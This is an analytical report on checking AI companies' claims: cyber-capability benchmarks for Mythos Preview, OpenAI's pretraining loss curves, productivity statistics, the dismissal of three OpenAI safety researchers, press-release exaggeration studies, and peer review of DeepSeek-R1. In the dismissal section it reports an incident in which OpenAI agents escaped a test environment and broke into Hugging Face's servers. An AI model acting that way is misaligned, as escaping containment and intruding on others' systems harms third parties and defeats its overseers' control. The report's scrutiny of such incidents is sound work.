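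In its review, Epoch separates two abilities that Anthropic had announced together: finding software flaws and exploiting known ones. For exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, but Epoch has no doubt that Mythos was a large improvement. The difference did not show on several older benchmarks because both models scored close to the maximum.

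Epoch had to take many of these scores from the developers. Some come from OpenAI's system cards and some from Anthropic's own tests, and Epoch read others off published charts. For one Anthropic benchmark, it inferred a score of 100% from a remark that the model had exploited every flaw in the test. Some benchmarks counted a single attempt, while others allowed 8 or 16. The results from AISI and independent benchmarks such as ExploitBench are the most reassuring part of the index.

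For finding flaws, Epoch had no suitable public benchmark and relied on reports from the field.

| Evidence | In favour of a large gain | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations | 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May | Spending on the search rose sharply too |
| Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser | Rated the model as good as elite security researchers | It found no new types of flaw |
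| Palo Alto Networks, a security company | Did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks | The company also credits OpenAI's models |
| curl, a widely used and heavily checked program | One real flaw, of low severity | Four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no advance on earlier tools |

The rise in recorded flaws is hard to interpret, mainly because Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The rise could therefore reflect a better model or much more searching. Telling these apart would require giving Mythos and an older model the same budget and the same software. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is evidence against a large gain, although recognising a flaw in a chosen piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole program.

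Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. It thinks the practical gain came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. The curl result doesn't clearly support this, since four of the five reports were wrong. Yet the maintainers remarked on how few false alarms there were, perhaps because they were comparing the total with what other tools produce.

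Insurance Journal reported that by May, some people in cybersecurity considered the early fears overstated. The lack of a catastrophe in the first weeks is weak evidence about the model's abilities, because attackers didn't have the model. It could equally mean that the restriction worked.

### Statistics that only the company can produce

Companies also publish figures about their own work that outsiders can interpret but not recompute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He wants developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress and to agree on safety limits based on it. He acknowledges that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands.

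Loss is the average surprise of a model at each token of a text:

loss = −(1/N) × sum of log p(token, given the tokens before it),

where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, if the logarithms are natural. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

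METR published this calculation, so anyone can repeat it, but outsiders can't repeat the measurements behind it. OpenAI measured the losses on text from its own code, which nobody else has. Outsiders couldn't measure the losses on a different text either, because OpenAI does not sell these base models with full token probabilities.

Outsiders have suggested several explanations for the sudden change. In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements all at once. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up and will not necessarily continue. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried the line's shape could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little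 held-out text.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. If a tokenizer produces fewer and longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse. OpenAI may not have corrected for this. The change came too early to explain the drop in 2026, but it could have made some of the earlier progress look smaller than it was, which would make the factor of seven too large. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the loss per character of text.

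A lower loss doesn't translate directly into greater ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. General capability indexes also show no break in trend matching the one in the losses. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesise that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

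On 4 December, Anthropic published its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praises loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in basing limits on it, since loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Different tokenizers and test texts also make the two companies' curves hard to compare. An evaluator with access to both companies' models could measure them all on one private text and report the loss per character. This would be a fairly small request compared with METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic.

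Anthropic's statistics on its own productivity are even harder to interpret. In September 2026, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, which makes the 26% figure doubtful because Epoch AI found that models tend to prefer their own work to better work by people. A constant bias would affect the trend less, and the increase is large. But readers would need a sample of the rated tasks, and human ratings of them, to know what "led" means in practice.

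Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code as before and estimated that they were about four times as productive. METR (2026) urges caution about such figures because the amount of code is a poor guide to research productivity. In a separate note, METR's Thomas Kwa inferred from the same eightfold increase that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents probably made individual researchers more than twice as productive. A survey in the Mythos Preview system card is even less precise. Four of 18 respondents thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its harness. Even if those 18 were a random sample of the staff, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 48%.

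### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, partly because of a dispute over such contacts. By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had described reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

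On 9 October, OpenAI said that the three researchers had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what information was involved.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR published a detailed report in late August. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems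 possible to monitor, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it something OpenAI considered off limits. An outsider would need to see the messages and the policy to judge whether that happened. The researchers feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow third-party monitors inside the company.

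If employees become more cautious, evaluators will learn less even if the agreement stays the same, because they can only ask for documents they know exist. A written list of what staff may discuss with evaluators would help, and would also give a company firmer grounds for acting against someone who went beyond it.

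## Press releases, peer review and scientific merit

Few people read an evaluator's report. Most hear about a new model from the company's announcement or from news stories based on it. Publicity neither confirms nor refutes a result, and how much readers can learn from it depends on which results the company chooses to announce.

### What an announcement is worth

Suppose a company has 100 candidate results, half of them sound and half flawed. It announces 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the flawed ones, or 45 sound results and 30 flawed ones. An announced result therefore has a 60% chance of being sound, compared with 50% for a result picked at random from the original 100.

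The general rule uses odds:

odds after the announcement = odds before × (share of sound results announced ÷ share of flawed results announced).

Here the odds go from 1 to 1.5. Only the ratio of the two shares matters.

| Sound results announced | Flawed results announced | Chance that an announced result is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% |

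The case in the last row can happen because a flaw sometimes makes a result more newsworthy. If leaked test questions raise a model's score to a record, the company is more likely to announce the score. The mistaken account of GPT-5's work on the Erdős problems was also much more exciting than the correct one.

Outsiders don't know the real shares for any company, but they can consider its incentives. A company that announces a proof has good reason to check it first, because it knows that mathematicians will look for errors and that it may have to withdraw the proof publicly, as OpenAI did with three manuscripts in October 2026. It has less incentive to check a statistic about its own productivity, which nobody else can recompute. So an announcement is probably better evidence when outsiders can test the claim, even if none has yet.

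News coverage usually adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppose three outlets report a result from the example above, and all three rely on the company's post. The chance that the result is sound is still 60%. A reader who treated the stories as independent evidence, each as informative as the announcement, would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times and arrive at 77%.

### Exaggeration in university press releases

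In the best-known study of exaggeration in science publicity, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 health research press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal papers behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for claims in the press releases and news stories that went further than the papers.

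For example, they rated causal claims on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is near the bottom, and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" is at the top. If a paper reported only an association and its press release claimed causation, they counted the press release as exaggerated. Two people independently rated about a quarter of the material and agreed 91% of the time.

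| Type of claim | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated, if the press release did | News stories that exaggerated, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causes inferred from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration that journalists are often blamed for was already in the press releases. Sumner and colleagues assign most of the responsibility to scientists, because they usually help write the releases and approve them before they go out.

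The study does not prove that the press releases caused the exaggerated news. Press officers and journalists may independently make the same mistake about some papers. Papers are also an imperfect baseline, because a press release that repeats a paper's overstatement counts as accurate.

Exaggerated press releases did not get significantly more coverage. In each of the three categories, they were about seven percentage points more likely to lead to at least one news story, a difference that could be due to chance. But the confidence intervals extend to gains of 21 to 27 points, so the study can't rule out a sizeable benefit. It also found no sign that caveats reduced coverage.

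Bratton, Adams and colleagues repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015 and again found that exaggeration in the news was associated with exaggeration in the press release (*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, 2019). *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that overstated causal claims in press releases had become less common since the 2014 study, though the timing alone doesn't show that the study caused the decline.

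### Do the findings apply to AI companies?

Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI companies' announcements. One obstacle is that the method requires comparing each announcement with a separate scientific paper, and a launch post is often the fullest account of a result.

Researchers studying AI news coverage have mostly examined whose views it reflects. In *An Industry-Led Debate?*, a 2018 report for the Reuters Institute, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined 760 articles from British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The report came out years before ChatGPT and did not measure whether the articles were accurate.

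The finding that news stories repeat their source's claims probably applies to AI companies too, perhaps even more strongly. A health journalist can open the journal paper and see that it reports only a correlation, but a technology journalist can't run an unreleased model and may have only the company's post on launch day.

The rates of 33% to 40% don't carry over to companies' launch posts. A company has more reason to exaggerate than a university because it is selling the product, but it also takes a bigger risk because rivals and customers can test a released model within hours. It also doesn't need to exaggerate to get coverage, since a new model from OpenAI or Google will be in the news whatever the launch post contains.

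University press releases tended to overstate what a finding meant. In the disputes over Llama 4 and GPT-6 Astra, most of the numbers were accurate, but readers misinterpreted them because they didn't know which version or harness had produced them. A study that only looked for claims stronger than those in the technical report would miss this problem.

### What DeepSeek's referees asked for

Peer review is the traditional check on such claims, but AI companies rarely submit their main models to it. DeepSeek-R1 is thought to be the first major language model to be peer reviewed, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek published the weights and a preprint in January 2025. The reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* that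 September.

R1's main novelty was its training. For each mathematics or programming question, the model generated 16 answers, and a program rewarded the correct ones. DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, without human-written worked examples. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

In response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down its human-like descriptions of the model and added details about the training data and safety. The revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that R1 often writes "I" when it reasons because human annotators rewrote some of its reasoning in a conversational style and DeepSeek used a language model to produce more examples like these. The preprint warns that the vivid reasoning "primarily reflect[s] DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.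 This correction is valuable because many users had believed R1's reasoning showed them its thoughts. But the *Nature* version still presents a passage in which the model writes "Wait, wait" as an "aha moment" that shows the "power and beauty" of the method.

The new information about data covers the questions used in reinforcement learning, including 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science. DeepSeek published samples of this data but not the full training data. In the essay *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a researcher who published a critique of the study complains that even the 83-page supplement does not give the specific sources of the data or explain how DeepSeek collected it. The researcher compares this to a chemistry experiment with unnamed reagents.

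The gap matters because the method depends on the model that DeepSeek started with. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the referees, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that if every answer to a question is wrong, the model gets no reward and learns nothing. The starting model therefore has to guess fairly well already, and it learned to do so through pretraining on data that nobody outside DeepSeek can inspect. Kambhampati praised the company for having "basically showed its hand", but he thinks it is impossible to tell whether a model solves a benchmark problem by reasoning or from memory.

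The referees also asked about reports that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. In the revised preprint, DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It denies adding such answers intentionally, but that denial covers only the last phase of pretraining.

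Lewis Tunstall, another referee, told *Nature*'s reporter that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's output. Other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method were what mainly reassured him, because they suggested that it works well enough without that output. These attempts are better evidence than DeepSeek's denial, but they show only that the company didn't need to copy.

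Peer review therefore improved the description of R1 more than it tested the model. Anyone could already check the scores using the public weights, which people had downloaded 10.9 million times by September. If R1 had been a closed model, the referees could have asked for the same changes to the text, but readers would have had to trust DeepSeek's results or test whatever model its API served.

### Two papers that appeared without code

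*Nature* had twice before published prominent AI results from Google without the code, and scientists protested both times.

| Paper | What the company withheld at publication | How outsiders could check the result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's breast-screening system, January 2020 | Code, trained model and some training details | They could read the description | Google added training details but kept the code |
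| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Code and weights | They could use a website with a daily limit | Google DeepMind released the code after six months |
| DeepSeek-R1, September 2025 | Most of the training data | They could download and run the model | Other laboratories had already tried the method |

In the breast-screening paper, McKinney and colleagues reported that Google's system made fewer errors than radiologists on mammograms from Britain and the United States. They did not publish the code, explaining that it relied heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware. In October 2020, Benjamin Haibe-Kains of the University of Toronto and many co-authors objected in *Nature* that nobody could reproduce the work without the code and the missing training details. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes his description of the paper as "a very exciting study that has nothing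 to do with science".

That goes too far, since McKinney and colleagues described a real test with a clear outcome. But the objection to the secrecy was sound, because other hospitals could not find out whether the system would work on their own patients, which is the main thing they need to know.

*Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) presents a practical remedy for this, a collection of breast-screening models with software that sets them up and measures their accuracy on the user's own images. A hospital can then compare several models on its own patients. This only works for models whose developers contribute them, though, and most cancer-imaging researchers don't even share their code. Of the 371 studies reviewed in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, 65 shared any code. The share was 16% up to 2023 and works out at 19% for later studies, so improvement is slow.

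AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as drugs. Google DeepMind offered a website where scientists could make a limited number of predictions a day, and the paper described the algorithm in pseudocode. More than 1,000 people signed a letter of protest. One of its organisers, Roland Dunbrack, had refereed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. *Nature* defended its decision to publish the paper without the code in an editorial, arguing that private companies do much of the world's research and that journals should encourage them to publish.

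Google DeepMind released the code in November 2024 and let academics apply for the weights. By then, the paper's detailed description had helped other groups build similar models. That partly supports *Nature*'s argument, because a launch post would have given them less to work with. Still, referees can't look for mistakes in code they can't run, and a journal has the most power to demand the code before publication.

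### Closed models under the NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, requires authors to fill in a checklist about their paper. NeurIPS asks for a reasonable way to reproduce the results but does not insist on published code. For a new language model, this can be either access to the model or enough information to build one like it. The checklist explicitly allows for closed models, so access can be limited, for example to registered users, as long as other researchers have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". Authors can also answer "no" to a question if they give a good reason.

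This is a sensible minimum for a model on sale, but it sets no minimum time for keeping the path open. A paper can meet the requirement in May with a model that the company retires in December. The word "verifying" could also cover some results from unreleased models, such as Lean proofs, though a benchmark score from such a model would be much less likely to qualify.

### Consumer law and unsupported claims

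Companies in the United States also need evidence for what they tell customers. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices, applied this rule to an AI accuracy score. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In independent testing, the tool was right 53% of the time on general-purpose text, according to the FTC's announcement of a proposed settlement. The agency alleged that the model behind the tool had been trained to classify only academic writing, although Workado had claimed a much wider range of material.

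The FTC's final order forbids Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. The company also has to keep that evidence and report on its compliance. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, a law firm, dates the order to 28 August 2025. Each violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the complaint alleged that Workado's accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that the company could not substantiate it at the time. Under this legal theory, a company can break the law by making a claim it cannot yet substantiate, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

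The order has limited value for researchers, because Workado must keep its evidence but need not publish it. The case was also easy, since anyone could try the detector on ordinary text and its 53% accuracy was close to chance. The evidence a company needs to support a benchmark score is much less clear when the score is accurate in one harness and misleading in another. Crowell & Moring notes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for such evidence are still developing, and expects them to require information about how a company trained and tested its model. If they do, regulators could see some of the information that companies now keep secret.

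In October 2026 an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed two much larger companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In the subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, the FTC asks mainly about security incidents and safeguards, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. It also requests marketing materials. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

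A subpoena is a request for evidence, so it doesn't show that either company did anything wrong. The marketing materials could include benchmark scores, but nothing public suggests that the FTC is investigating those. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

### Speed and scrutiny

Companies can reasonably argue for announcing results before peer review. The *Nature* version of the R1 paper came out eight months after the model. If DeepSeek had kept R1 secret until then, other laboratories would have had to wait eight months to start their own checks. Review on that timescale would be even less useful now, since OpenAI replaced the first GPT-6 Astra within about two months.

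The argument against speed is that people act on the first version of a story. The US stock market fell sharply after R1's release in January 2025, but DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of training R1 until September. It reported $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model R1 was built on. Until then, investors who had heard that DeepSeek's models were cheap could not check how much R1 had cost to train. If AI news follows its sources as closely as health news does, an error in the announcement will appear in most of the stories before peer review begins.

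Announcing results quickly helps the public most when the company also releases something that people can test, such as weights, a working API or a complete proof. It is much harder to defend when there is nothing to check, as with the mathematical results that OpenAI announced without details in September 2026. A company can also release quickly and still go through peer review, as DeepSeek did when it released its model first and answered the referees' questions afterwards.
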